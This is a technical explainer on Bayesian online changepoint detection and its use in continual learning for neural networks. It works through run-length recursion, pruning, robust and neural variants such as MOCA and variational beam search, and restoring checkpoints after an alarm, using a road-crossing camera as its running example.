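Multiplying many densities can produce numbers too small for a computer to store. Without normalisation, the weights in the crossing example would reach this limit after about 520 ordinary images. Even with normalisation, the weights of unlikely run lengths can round to zero, so Gundersen's *Implementing Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* uses logarithms. The shorter code in Gundersen's earlier tutorial, *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, mistakenly passes a variance to a function that expects a standard deviation, which makes the predictions for short run lengths too broad.

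### Two dark images

The confident learner at the crossing, from the earlier example, has a long-run belief of N(0, 0.01), a fresh prior of N(0, 9) and a hazard of 0.01. Suppose the program has ruled out every run length except 100 and 0, which have weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and the next two images both have a darkness of 3.

| Image | Hypothesis | Weight before | Density of 3 | Product | Probability |
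|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 0.990 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 85% |
| First | Change just before this image | 0.010 | 0.0804 | 0.0008 | 15% |
| Second | No change | 0.842 | 0.0050 | 0.0042 | 9% |
| Second | Change before the first dark image | 0.148 | 0.2826 | 0.0419 | 89% |
| Second | Change just before this image | 0.010 | 0.0804 | 0.0008 | 2% |

The probability that a change has occurred is 15% after the first dark image, matching the Bayes factor surprise calculation, and 91% after the second. It rises so much because, under the hypothesis that the change came before the first dark image, that image has already shifted the belief to N(2.7, 0.9), which predicts darkness near 3. The program's average prediction for the next image, weighted over all run lengths, rises from 0 to 0.43 and then to 2.56.

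If a lorry caused the first dark image and the second image's value is back at 0, the probability of a change falls from 15% to about 2%. In this case, one more image is enough to distinguish an outlier from a lasting change.

### Why run length zero cannot trigger an alarm

It seems natural to raise an alarm when run length zero becomes probable. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023), for example, describes P(r_t = 0) as the probability of a change point at time t. But in the original recursion with a constant hazard, this probability never moves. Let E = Σ_r w_r π_r. The change-point step gives run length zero a weight of hE, and the growth step gives all the other run lengths a total of (1 − h)E. After normalisation,

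P(r_t = 0 | data) = hE / (hE + (1 − h)E) = h.

In the example, P(r_t = 0) is 1% whether the latest image has a darkness of 0, 3 or 300, because a run length of zero places the change after the latest observation and the program has no data from the new segment yet. An alarm based on this probability would sound at every step if its threshold were below 1%, and never if it were higher. If the hazard depends on the run length, P(r_t = 0) is the average hazard over the probable run lengths, which is still a poor measure of change.

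*Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points (Supplementary Material)* contains a variant that scores the latest observation under the fresh prior in the change-point step. Run length zero then means that the latest observation is the first of a new segment, and its probability depends on the data. This probability would be 15% after the first dark image but only 2% after the second, because most of the weight would have moved to run length one. An alarm on run length zero could therefore still miss the change.

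Two better rules work with either version. The first is to add up the probability of all short run lengths, such as 0 to 20, and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In the example, the total is 91% after two dark images. The threshold has to allow for the hazard, which alone would put 19% on these run lengths if the data carried no information. The program also has to check at every step, because the total falls again once the new segment is more than 20 steps old.

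Under the second rule, a sudden drop in the most probable run length signals a change. In the original recursion, that length is 101 after the first dark image and 2 after the second, so the estimate correctly places the change just before the first dark image.

A 91% probability of a change does not limit false alarms the way Ville's inequality does. If the model were exactly right, 9% of the alarms raised at that probability would be false. If the hazard or prior is wrong, the share could be quite different, so a user still needs a stable stretch of data to set the threshold.

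### The growing cost and how to limit it

After t observations there are t + 1 possible run lengths, and the program updates all of them at the next step. A stream of 100,000 images therefore requires about five billion updates. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the longest run lengths when their total probability is below a small limit such as 0.0001. The average amount of computation per step then depends on the typical length of a segment rather than the length of the stream. Another common method keeps only a fixed number of the most probable run lengths.

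Pruning can remove a run length that would have become probable later. Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, give an example with a change at step 1,500. A program that kept 50 candidate dates had discarded some of the best ones by step 1,600, before there was enough evidence to recognise them. Their algorithm merges candidates instead. It looks for two neighbouring dates, i and i + 1, that lead to nearly the same belief about the data after the change, and uses one belief for both. It chooses the pair with the smallest value of

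w_i × TV(f_i, f_{i+1}),

where f_i is the belief for date i and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event. Every date keeps its own share of the probability, but the number of beliefs to update stays fixed.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on 500 simulated streams with one change, after setting each method's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of streams without a change. Each approximate method kept 50 candidates. The last column measures how closely the set of dates holding 95% of the probability matched the exact set, with 1 for a perfect match:

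| Change | Method | False or missing alarms | Average delay | Match with exact dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Exact | 4% | 282 | 1.00 |
| Mean | Merging | 4% | 282 | 0.90 |
| Mean | Pruning | 8% | 306 | 0.14 |
| Slope, with a jump | Exact | 2% | 346 | 1.00 |
| Slope, with a jump | Merging | 2% | 348 | 0.92 |
| Slope, with a jump | Pruning | 9% | 409 | 0.04 |

Pruning degraded the alarm relatively little when the mean changed, and its most probable date usually agreed with the exact one. However, its range of plausible dates was far too narrow and could exclude the true date, which would matter to a learner that has to restore a checkpoint from safely before the change. Merging cannot directly replace pruning in the original method, because Bagel allows for only one change at a time and has to restart after each alarm.

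### A wrong hazard

The hazard controls the balance between false alarms and delay. The next table shows the probability of a change after one, two and three images with a darkness of 3, starting from the long-run belief N(0, 0.01). The last column shows how often one ordinary daytime image would push the probability above 50%.

| Hazard | One dark image | Two | Three | Ordinary images that pass 50% |
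|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 99% | over 99.9% | 1 in 160 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 91% | 99.8% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.7% | 50% | 98% | 1 in 48,000 |

For a shift this large, a hazard set ten times too low delays detection by about one image. The delay is longer for smaller shifts. Once the program has the new mean, a tenfold error in the hazard adds about as many images to the detection delay as a tenfold increase in the average time to false alarm adds for Page's test.

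Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010), in *Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems*, treat the hazard as another unknown and infer it from the data. A simple case shows how this can work. If every hazard between 0 and 1 were equally likely at first, and the program knew that a changes had occurred in n steps, its estimate would be

(a + 1) / (n + 2).

In practice the number of changes is also uncertain, so the program needs a probability for each combination of run length and number of changes. After 1,000 steps there are about half a million combinations, which makes pruning even more important. Wilson and colleagues extend the model to hazard rates that change over time, and report that the extended model identified changes effectively in artificial and real data with complex hazard rates.

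Learning the hazard works best when changes are frequent. After two changes in 1,000 steps, the estimate is 0.003, but the 95% range is about 0.0006 to 0.007. A continual learner with long tasks may see few changes, so its estimate would depend heavily on the prior for most of the stream.

### Outliers

One extreme image can cause a lasting error in the recursion. Suppose a lorry fills the frame at the crossing, giving a darkness of 8, and the following images are back at 0. The density of 8 is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ under the daytime belief but 0.005 under the fresh prior, so the program assigns almost all the probability to a new segment having begun. This segment's belief is N(7.2, 0.9), which predicts the next daytime image very badly, so the program infers a second change and starts learning about daylight again from the fresh prior. Further daytime images cannot correct the mistake, because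 two changes remain over a million times more probable than none.

Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, reduce this problem by replacing Bayes' rule within each segment. Their update uses score matching, which compares the slopes of log densities rather than the densities themselves, and gives less weight to extreme observations. For a normal distribution, the weight is

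1 / (1 + ((x − μ)/σ²)²),

where μ and σ² are fixed reference values for the mean and variance. With μ = 0 and σ² = 1, an image at 0 has a weight of 1, and the lorry's image has a weight of 1/65.

With this weight, a segment in the crossing example that starts with the lorry learns little from that image, so its belief is about N(1.0, 7.9). This belief predicts the following daytime images well enough that the program no longer reports a second change. The program still reports the first change, because the weight affects what a belief learns from an image but does not raise the tiny density that the daytime belief gave the image when it arrived.

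Altamirano and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated streams, each with 600 observations, six changes and 2% outliers. Of the changes the robust method reported, 91% were correct, compared with 60% for the standard method. It found 88% of the true changes, compared with 83%, and its average delay was 1.6 steps, compared with 1.1. They conclude that robustness causes no extra delay. The difference is small compared with the variation between streams, but ten streams are too few to rule out a modest extra delay.

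Another test used minute-by-minute values of the Dow Jones share index from a day in April 2013, when a false report of explosions at the White House made the index fall 150 points before it recovered almost at once. The standard method reported three changes and the robust one reported none. On measurements from drilling a well, the robust method found the lasting changes between layers of rock with the outliers left in, whereas earlier researchers had usually removed them first. It was about ten times faster on these measurements than an earlier robust version because its posterior distributions have exact formulas.

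Altamirano and colleagues calculated the reference values from each complete dataset, which a live system could not do because later observations would not have arrived yet. They found that the results were not very sensitive to this choice. A live system could instead calculate the values from an early stable stretch of data. After a real change, however, observations far from the old reference values would still receive low weights, which could slow learning in the new segment.

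### Whole images

Most uses of the recursion involve one or a few numbers at a time, but *BLAST* (Zheng and Mak, 2025) applies it to whole images without class labels. It assumes that every image in a segment is the same underlying picture plus independent noise in each pixel. The fresh prior for the picture is a deep Gaussian Markov random field, a normal distribution built from layers of small image filters. *BLAST* fits the filters to a few dozen reference images, so that the prior gives higher probability to pictures with similar edges and textures. Because all the layers are linear, the predictive distribution is still normal and has an exact formula.

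For an image with p pixels, a direct calculation would take about p³ operations for each run length. Zheng and Mak do the slowest part once, before monitoring begins, which leaves about p². That is four million operations for their images of 50 by 40 pixels, but a trillion for an image of one megapixel. They also suggest capping the run length for long streams.

In three simulations, the images changed in texture, in the position of an edge or in brightness. With a hazard of 0.05, BLAST's most probable run length fell soon after each change. A version of BLAST whose prior ignored the relations between pixels was slower in all three simulations. MMD detected the change in brightness quickly but was slow to detect the changes in texture and edge position. The comparisons plot monitoring scores over time without giving average delays or false-alarm rates, so they don't show how the methods would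 rank at equal false-alarm rates.

BLAST assumes a fixed picture, which also limits its use at the crossing. In one of Zheng and Mak's tests, a car entered a street scene, and the run length stayed near zero while the car moved through it. They wanted this result, but at the crossing it would mean an alarm for every vehicle. The crossing software has to detect a change in the kind of traffic, which requires a model of many different images from the same distribution.

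### The obstacle for neural networks

The recursion needs a predictive density π_r for every run length r. This density has an exact formula for simple models, such as a normal distribution with a conjugate prior, but not for a neural network with millions of weights. A network also has no small set of sufficient statistics that can replace the training data, so each run length would need its own network, trained only on the data since the supposed change. After 1,000 steps there would be 1,000 networks, and pruning to 50 would still leave 50 to train at every step. Approximate versions of the recursion exist for networks, but their probabilities are not exact.

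A simpler remedy is to run the recursion on a single number that the network produces, such as the loss. The pseudocode above then works almost unchanged. If the variance is also unknown, the predictive distribution becomes a Student's t distribution, which still has an exact formula. As with the checkpoint test, the number should come from a frozen model, because the loss of a network in training drifts even when the data don't change.

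Monitoring a single number also makes it practical to model regular variation. Yang and colleagues monitored the average number of tokens that language models generated for coding requests on Microsoft's Azure service, in five-minute intervals over a week in 2024. Their model included a trend and a daily cycle, and they calibrated the alarm on the first day, a Friday. The method detected three changes and estimated that they occurred on Saturday, Sunday and Monday mornings. The alarms came 35 minutes after the first estimated change, 100 minutes after the third, and about 23 hours after the second, which was mainly a change in the daily pattern.

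No record of true changes exists for these data, so the accuracy of the alarms is unknown. Their dates suggest that an ordinary weekend set them off, which a model calibrated on one Friday could not anticipate. Adding a similar daily cycle to the crossing program could keep it from raising an alarm every dusk, but the program would need several weeks of data to learn that Saturdays are different.

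## Building change detection into a neural network

The exact run-length recursion would need a separate network for every possible run length. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (Harrison, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by keeping one shared network and storing only a small set of statistics for each run length. *Detecting and Adapting to Irregular Distribution Shifts in Bayesian Online Learning* (Li, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) lets all the weights adapt but follows only a few possible histories of changes. Both methods infer changes while the network learns, without task labels.

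### MOCA: one network, many run lengths

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. It normally requires training data already divided into tasks. Harrison and colleagues' method, MOCA (meta-learning via online changepoint analysis), trains on an undivided stream, although each input still needs its class label or other correct answer.

The shared network turns an input into a list of features, and its weights stay fixed after training. A small adaptive part then learns the current task from those features. For regression, this part is a Bayesian linear model called ALPaCA. With 32 features and one output, it stores 1,056 numbers per run length, regardless of the shared network's size. For classification, Harrison and colleagues introduced PCOC, which counts the examples of each class and describes their features with a normal distribution.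 In a third version, the stored statistics are the memory state of a recurrent network.

Suppose the crossing software considers only two run lengths. It gives 99% to a run length of 100, which means that the daytime task continues, and 1% to a run length of zero, which in MOCA means that the image now arriving is the first of a new task. The daytime statistics and the fresh prior for darkness are the same as in the earlier examples. One step then goes as follows:

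1. The image arrives, with a darkness of 3. The fresh prior gives this a higher density than the daytime statistics do, so the probability of a change rises from 1% to 15%.
2. The software predicts the class. The daytime statistics give 90% to "bicycle" and 5% each to "car" and "pedestrian", while the fresh prior gives a third to each. Weighting these predictions by 85% and 15% gives "bicycle" about 82%.
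3. The label arrives, and it is "car". The mixture gave this 9%, so the loss is about 2.4. The fresh prior predicted the label better than the daytime statistics did, which raises the probability of a change to 54%.
4. Each set of statistics learns from the image and its label. All run lengths then grow by one, and a new run length of zero receives the hazard rate, 1%.

Only the first of these updates can happen before the label arrives, and it requires a base learner that models the inputs. PCOC does, but ALPaCA models only the label given the input. Without a model of the inputs, the estimated probability of a change would still be 1% at the time of prediction, and would rise to only 6% once the label arrived.

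Every calculation in the step is differentiable, so backpropagation can carry the loss through the run-length probabilities to the shared network and the fresh prior. If the software loses accuracy because it recognises nightfall too slowly, training can change the features to make night easier to tell from day. Training also fits the fresh prior to the tasks in the stream. This addresses a problem with Bayes factor surprise, which needs a sensible fresh prior that random weights cannot provide. The method still assumes a hazard rate.

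#### Results

Harrison and colleagues compared MOCA with the same base learners using only the last 5, 10 or 50 examples. Where possible, they included an oracle that received the true task boundaries. On sine curves whose height and phase changed without warning, MOCA performed nearly as well as the oracle at every hazard rate they tried, and it usually identified a change within one step. On Rainbow MNIST, where each task gives the digits a particular colour, size and rotation, it performed nearly as well as the oracle when changes were rare. Six out of seven task changes altered the colour, so MOCA could usually detect a change before predicting the class.

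In miniImageNet, the learner sorted photographs into five broad groups, such as dogs, and each change replaced the specific kind of object shown for each group. MOCA beat the fixed windows at all hazard rates. It also predicted basketball players' movements better than the other methods, including a recurrent network that received the whole history and could in principle have learned to ignore old data.

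The fifth test was a decision problem in which only a few situations revealed that the rewards had changed. MOCA did best when changes were rare, but it was no better than the fixed windows when changes were frequent. The rewards might change again before it had found evidence of the previous change.

These tests measure how quickly a learner adapts to new tasks from the same source as its training tasks, not whether it remembers an old task. The shared network cannot forget after deployment because its weights are fixed, but the statistics for each run length always include the most recent example. After a long night at the crossing, no set of statistics describes daytime alone, so the software has to relearn the daytime statistics at dawn. Harrison and colleagues assume that each new task is an independent draw and leave the reuse of recurring tasks to future work.

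### Variational beam search: widening the old belief

Variational beam search, a method from Li and colleagues, uses a neural network that stores a mean and a variance for every weight. In ordinary Bayesian learning, the posterior after one batch becomes the prior for the next, and it can become too narrow for the network to adapt when the data changes. Li and colleagues call this "catastrophic remembering" and demonstrate it with 20 points around the line y = 0.7x − 0.5, followed by 20 around y = −0.7x + 0.5. Ordinary Bayesian learning fits the first line well but fails to move to the second, because it fits a single line to all 40 points and the best such line is nearly flat.

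Variational beam search adds a change variable s_t for each batch, which is 1 if the distribution has changed and 0 if it has not. If the old posterior has mean μ and covariance Σ, the next prior is

N(μ, Σ) if s_t = 0, and N(μ, Σ/β) if s_t = 1,

where β is between 0 and 1. Dividing the covariance by β leaves the mean alone but reduces the weight of all earlier evidence. With β = 2/3, evidence worth 300 examples counts as 200.

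#### The probability of a change

Let π be the probability of a change before the program sees batch x. Let p₁(x) be the probability of the batch under the widened prior, and p₀(x) its probability under the old one. Bayes' rule gives the same formula for the probability of a change as in the model of Liakoni and colleagues, with π as the hazard rate and the widened belief in place of the fresh prior. Dividing its top and bottom by π p₁(x) gives

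P(s_t = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), where a = log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) + log(π/(1 − π)).

The function 1/(1 + e^(−a)) is the sigmoid, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The change probability is therefore the sigmoid of the sum of a log-likelihood ratio and the prior log-odds of a change.

The choice of β and π can make the rule far too sensitive or hardly sensitive at all. Suppose the confident crossing learner has belief N(0, 0.01) and β is 2/3. If π is one half, a change is the more probable explanation whenever an image is more than about one standard deviation from the prediction, which happens with 32% of ordinary daytime images. If π is 1%, even a darkness of 30 would not make a change the more probable explanation, because widening the belief's variance from 0.01 to 0.015 barely improves the prediction. The change variable is therefore a way to control learning, and anyone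 using it as an alarm would have to calibrate it on stable data.

#### The version for neural networks

For a neural network, p₀(x) and p₁(x) are integrals over all possible weights, which no program can calculate exactly. Li and colleagues replace the logarithm of each with a lower bound. For s = 0 and s = 1, the program looks for the distribution q over the weights z that maximises

L_s = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q ‖ prior_s).

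The first term rewards weights that predict the batch well, and the second penalises distance from the prior, which is the old posterior for s = 0 and the widened one for s = 1. The program thus trains the network twice on each batch. To find the probability m of a change, it maximises

m (L₁ + log π − log m) + (1 − m) (L₀ + log(1 − π) − log(1 − m)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(m/(1 − m)) = L₁ − L₀ + log(π/(1 − π)). This is the earlier formula with the difference between the bounds in place of the log-likelihood ratio. The result can be wrong if one bound is tighter than the other.

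With thousands of images in a batch, L₁ and L₀ can differ by thousands of nats, which would put m at almost exactly 0 or 1. In the image experiments, Li and colleagues therefore divided the difference by 20,000. If π is one half, a difference of 2,000 nats then gives a change probability of 52%. With this scaling, several explanations remain plausible, but m is no longer the probability that Bayes' rule would give.

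#### Correcting a decision later

A greedy version of the method chooses the more probable value of s_t after each batch and discards the other, so it can miss a change that no single batch makes obvious. Beam search keeps the K most probable histories, each with its own version of the network. At every batch, each history splits into one with a change and one without, and the search reduces the 2K results to K. Near-copies of one history could fill all K places, so Li and colleagues drop the least probable third and then keep at least one descendant of each remaining history.

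To see how this can correct a mistake, suppose the crossing learner with belief N(0, 0.01) receives two images with a darkness of 3. Let π be 1% and β be 0.01, so that a change widens the belief to N(0, 1):

| History | After one dark image | After two |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 94% | 33% |
| Change at the first dark image | 6% | 65% |
| Change at the second dark image | – | 2% |

The greedy version would choose "no change" after the first image and discard the alternative. It would then make the same choice at every later image, because no single image provides enough evidence. A program that keeps two histories switches to "change" after the second image, because the first image updated the widened belief much more, and so that belief predicts the second image better.

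The percentages in the table come from multiplying each history's weight by the probability it gave to the new image, as Bayes' rule requires. Li and colleagues' printed formula and pseudocode leave out this factor and multiply a history's weight only by the probability of a change, or of no change, given that history. Under the printed rule, "no change" would still have 88% after the second image. A history that fits badly loses weight only by repeatedly splitting it with the alternative "a change has just happened", so corrections can take much longer, though they still occur. In Li and colleagues' demonstration, which had 30 noisy measurements and two jumps, the history with both jumps first had the most weight at step 23.

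### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues compared their method with a version of the run-length recursion, with a learner that never forgets deliberately, and with constant Bayesian forgetting. Constant forgetting does not try to detect changes. Before every batch, it pulls the old posterior q part of the way back to the initial prior p₀:

next prior ∝ p₀^(1−β) q^β.

This is Variational SMiLe's log-averaging rule with a fixed mixing weight, so the learner forgets at the same rate whether or not anything has changed.

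The image streams came from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each had 100 batches, and the researchers periodically rotated, shifted and rescaled all the images. The other streams used linear regression to predict whether programs were malware, the concentration of a gas from drifting chemical sensors, and changes in electricity prices. The table gives accuracy for images and average absolute error, multiplied by 100, for the rest:

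| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Malware error | Sensor error | Electricity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational beam search, six histories | 69.2% | 89.6% | 11.61 | 10.53 | 7.28 |
| Run-length recursion, better of two settings | 67.3% | 88.8% | 12.74 | 24.31 | 12.49 |
| Constant forgetting | 69.8% | 89.9% | 11.71 | 11.40 | 13.37 |
| No deliberate forgetting | 66.7% | 88.7% | 13.27 | 24.90 | 16.59 |

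These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the image network had only four convolutional layers. They are still awkward for change detection, because constant forgetting had the highest accuracy on both image streams. Its lead over beam search was smaller than the reported uncertainty (0.8 or 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on SVHN), so the two methods performed about equally well. But constant forgetting needs only one version of the network, while beam search with six histories took ten hours on six graphics processors.

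Li and colleagues conjecture that constant forgetting did well because the changes were fairly evenly spaced. Their supplement describes a new transformation after every third batch. On such a stream, a single forgetting rate can suit every period. If changes came in clusters, the same rate would discard useful evidence between clusters and adapt too slowly within them. The explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments varied only the spacing. Beam search beat constant forgetting on the three streams with natural changes, by a wide margin on electricity prices and a tiny one on malware, but those streams also used different data and a much simpler model.

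The sensor result is the clearest evidence that deciding when to forget helps. According to the supplement, widening did not work best on this stream, so Li and colleagues replaced it with the pull towards the initial prior that constant forgetting uses. Beam search then differed from constant forgetting mainly in applying this pull only when it inferred a change, although their values of β also differed. Its error was 10.53, about 8% lower than the 11.40 of constant forgetting. With a single history the error was 10.86, so most of the gain came from the change variable and the rest from keeping several histories.

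The run-length recursion's error of 24.31 is partly due to a poor match between its assumptions and the data. The tuned hazard rate, which is the assumed probability of a complete break at each step, was 0.6 on the sensor stream and 0.9 on electricity prices. But the sensors drifted over 36 months rather than changing completely at most steps, and a full reset discards whatever the old and new conditions have in common.

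Variational beam search needs class labels only if the network's loss needs them. Li and colleagues used it without labels to track how word use changed in historical texts. In records of the US Congress, the method dated a change in the meaning of "atom" to 1945, when the word's closest neighbour shifted from "element" to "nuclear".

### Why widening does not prevent forgetting

Using the old posterior as a prior protects earlier learning much as elastic weight consolidation does. The prior adds a penalty of ½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) for moving the weights away from their old values. When the method detects a change, it divides Σ by β, which multiplies this penalty by β. This weakens the protection of old knowledge just when training on new data starts to threaten it.

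In the two-weight model, training on the second example with the full penalty moved the weights from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1). If the model detects the change and widens its belief with β = 0.5, training moves them to (0.33, 1) instead. The answer to the new input is then closer to its target of 0 (0.33 instead of 0.5), but the answer to the old input is further from its target of 2 (1.33 instead of 1.5).

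The loss also compounds over repeated changes. With β = 2/3, ten detected changes reduce the weight of the original evidence to less than 2%. If the crossing software widened its belief at every dusk and dawn, the evidence from Monday morning would have almost no influence by Saturday morning, even though the two mornings look much the same.

This suits Li and colleagues' aim, which is to fit the most recent batch while using what helps from earlier ones. They score predictions on current or upcoming data, so a learner could score well after forgetting everything that no longer applied. A continual learner that must also handle old conditions needs something widening does not provide, such as a saved checkpoint, a replay buffer or separate modules for separate tasks.

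### Later Bayesian filters

Much of the later work replaces the yes-or-no change variable with a continuous amount of forgetting. In *Non-Stationary Learning of Neural Networks with Automatic Soft Parameter Reset*, Galashov, Titsias and colleagues (2024) make the weights drift towards the distribution they were initially drawn from, at a rate that adapts to the data. They report good performance in supervised and reinforcement learning.

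Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2024), in *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments*, organise about 20 methods by three choices: the model, the variable that represents change, and the prior that follows from that variable. The run-length recursion and variational beam search both fit this scheme. The researchers also propose a method that handles gradual and abrupt changes with a single run length. It calculates the probability ν that the current segment continues. If ν is below a threshold, it resets the belief to the initial prior. Otherwise it uses

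mean = ν μ + (1 − ν) μ₀, covariance = ν² Σ + (1 − ν²) Σ₀,

where μ₀ and Σ₀ belong to the initial prior. This forgets much faster than the exact rule. In the crossing example, a darkness of 3 gives ν = 0.85, which raises the variance from 0.01 to 2.5 before the learner uses the image. The estimated mean then moves to 2.1, compared with 0.43 under exact Bayesian inference. The learner would adapt quickly to nightfall, but a single lorry could disrupt it almost as much.

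In a test with slow periodic drift, the new method beat full resets, even when the full-reset method kept several run lengths. When slow drift came with occasional jumps, full resets did worse than the new method with up to three run lengths but better with more. Which method is better therefore depends on how the data change and how much computation is available.

Duran-Martin and colleagues also forecast hourly electricity demand before and after a Covid lockdown in March 2020. The full-reset method reset about twice a day before the lockdown, apparently because it treated the daily cycle as a series of changes. When the cycle flattened after the lockdown, the method stopped resetting and adapted more slowly. The new method had the lowest error over the whole period, from 2017 to 2020. In a separate test on artificial curves, the new method predicted best even though it reported far fewer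 changes than occurred. A learner can therefore predict well without locating the change points, so accurate predictions are not evidence that it could signal when another system should save a checkpoint.

Repeated widening can also make the uncertainty about a weight keep growing if new data provide little information about it. With β = 2/3, ten changes multiply its variance by 58. *ARCADE* (2025), a method for robots that learn how their own movements work, also allows anything between full retention and a full reset. The uncertainty of its predictions provably stays bounded if the number of changes is finite and the features are bounded, but the bound can rise in proportion to the number of changes.

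The opposite problem is a belief that becomes too certain to change. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes this problem in networks whose weights can only be positive or negative. Over a long stream, the probability of each sign drifts towards 0 or 1 until the weight almost never switches sign. The remedy is to limit the learner's memory to a window of N batches, removing the oldest batch's contribution as a new one is added. This requires no change detection, but by design the learner forgets any task that has not appeared within the window.

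If some weights hold stable knowledge while others track fast-changing targets, a single rate of forgetting won't suit them all. In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore learn a separate weight decay rate for each parameter during training. Their method is not Bayesian, and they apply it only to the network's final layer.

*Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, a system that, like MOCA, learns in advance how to adapt. It does this by training on labelled streams with many kinds of shift. AURA summarises the changes a network may need in a few hundred numbers and tracks these with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a quantity that drifts over time. A second network converts the numbers into a full set of weights. AURA has no change variable because its filter assumes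 some drift at every step.

Gerson and colleagues tested AURA on images whose corruption changed gradually, with labels for up to 15 of the 100 images at each step. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error rate was 41.8% without adaptation, 27.0% with a Kalman filter on the last layer, 22.4% with gradient descent and 14.3% with AURA. Part of AURA's advantage may come from its extra training on shifting streams. ROID, which uses all 100 images but no labels, had an error rate of 16.0%. The researchers write that AURA beat every label-free method on this dataset and on corrupted MNIST with as few as five labels per step, but their results table puts it slightly behind ROID on both, at 16.1% against 16.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% against 2.6% on MNIST. With 15 labels, AURA beat ROID on both. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the two were almost equal, at 26.7% for AURA and 26.5% for ROID, so a few labels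 and an elaborate filter did not always improve on adaptation without labels.

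## Responding to an alarm

A learner that has to keep its old skills must do more in response to an alarm than become less certain of its beliefs. By the time an alarm sounds, the learner has usually trained on some of the new data already, and it cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the change comes from a new task, the return of an old one, or a temporary obstruction such as a lorry in front of the camera.

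### The order of work

A careful response has six steps:

1. Hold updates. The program stops training but keeps making predictions, and it stores the incoming batches with any labels they have. If the alarm proves false, it trains on the stored batches and has lost only time.
2. Confirm the change on the next batches.
3. Estimate when the change happened. The checkpoint test gives the best split, Page's sum gives the step after it was last zero, and the run-length recursion gives a probability for every date.
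4. Restore the last checkpoint from before that date.
5. Protect the old knowledge, for example by freezing a module, saving an anchor for a penalty or moving examples from before the change into a replay buffer.
6. Train on the stored batches, using a new module if the task is new.

Checking later batches before responding to an alarm makes false alarms rarer but can delay the response. If noise triggers the detector on 5% of batches, independently, it triggers the detector on two given batches in a row only 0.25% of the time. If a real change triggers it on 90% of batches, also independently, the first two batches after the change both trigger it 81% of the time. In practice, disturbances are rarely independent from one batch to the next. A lorry that parks in view for two minutes appears in 120 images at one image per second, so the confirmation period has to last longer than the disturbances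 it is meant to exclude.

### Restoring a checkpoint

Restoring a checkpoint from before the change removes every update the learner made on new data during the detection delay.

Titsias and colleagues suggest that the checkpoints saved for their test can also be used to restore the learner after an alarm. With their settings, the program saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and keeps the last 100 batches. Suppose the data change at step 940 and the test detects it at step 1,000, after the learner has taken 61 steps on new data. The checkpoint from step 950 already includes 11 of those steps, so the program restores the one from step 900. This also discards 39 steps of valid training. The computation is lost, but the data are not, because the stored batches cover the whole period. The program can train again on batches 901 to 939 and use batches 940 to 1,000 for the new task.

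Dating the change even slightly too late can contaminate the restored model with new data. If the change came at step 948 and the program dated it to step 951, it would restore the checkpoint from step 950, which has already been trained on three steps of new data. Going back a few steps further than the estimate requires avoids this. With the run-length recursion, the program can choose a checkpoint from before the earliest plausible date.

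How much accuracy a reset saves is unknown. Titsias and colleagues measured how well their method detects changes but not the effect of a reset, and the algorithm in their paper continues from the current weights.

The storage needed to restore a model after an alarm depends on the model's size. An 18-layer residual network with 11.2 million weights takes about 45 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so two checkpoints take 90 megabytes. A hundred batches of ten CIFAR images add only 3 megabytes. A language model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes per copy at two bytes per weight, but if only an adapter is training, the program needs to copy only the adapter. Many optimisers also keep two running averages for every weight. New data affect these averages too, so restoring them along with the weights takes about three times as much storage.

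The checkpoints must also go back further than the longest likely delay. If that delay is thousands of steps, evenly spaced copies take up a lot of storage. Keeping copies that are roughly 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps old, and so on, takes less. Eleven copies then cover about 51,000 steps, and the program never has to go back much more than twice as far as the change, unless the change is less than 50 steps old.

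Restoring the earlier weights gives the learner a clean starting point, but it can still forget the old task once training resumes. The restored weights can anchor a penalty or act as a frozen teacher, and the estimated date of the shift separates examples of the old task from examples of the new one. Titsias and colleagues keep 100 examples of each finished task for replay. The discarded weights have partly adapted to the new data, so they could be a good starting point for a new module.

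### Four explanations for an alarm

Before step 6, the program has to decide where the stored batches belong. It can do this by comparing how well they fit the current module, each older module and a fresh start:

| Explanation | Evidence in the stored batches | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Later batches fit the current module again | Resume training, and keep the odd examples out of the replay buffer |
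| Drift within a task | The current module fits worse than before, but better than the alternatives | Keep training it, perhaps with more capacity |
| Return of an old task | An older module fits best | Switch to that module |
| New task | A fresh start fits better than every stored module | Add a module |

Posterior widening suits the second case. LargeMonitor instead uses a multimodal model to identify the cause, which needs no stored modules but gives no probability for each explanation.

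The third case matters most when a learner's conditions recur. Without it, the crossing software would add a module at every dusk and dawn, more than 700 a year.

### How a mixture model chooses

A mixture model turns these comparisons into probabilities. It consists of several experts, each of which describes one kind of data. A Dirichlet process is a prior that lets the number of experts grow. If n examples have arrived and expert k has received n_k of them, then before looking at the next example the prior gives

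P(expert k) = n_k / (n + α) and P(new expert) = α / (n + α),

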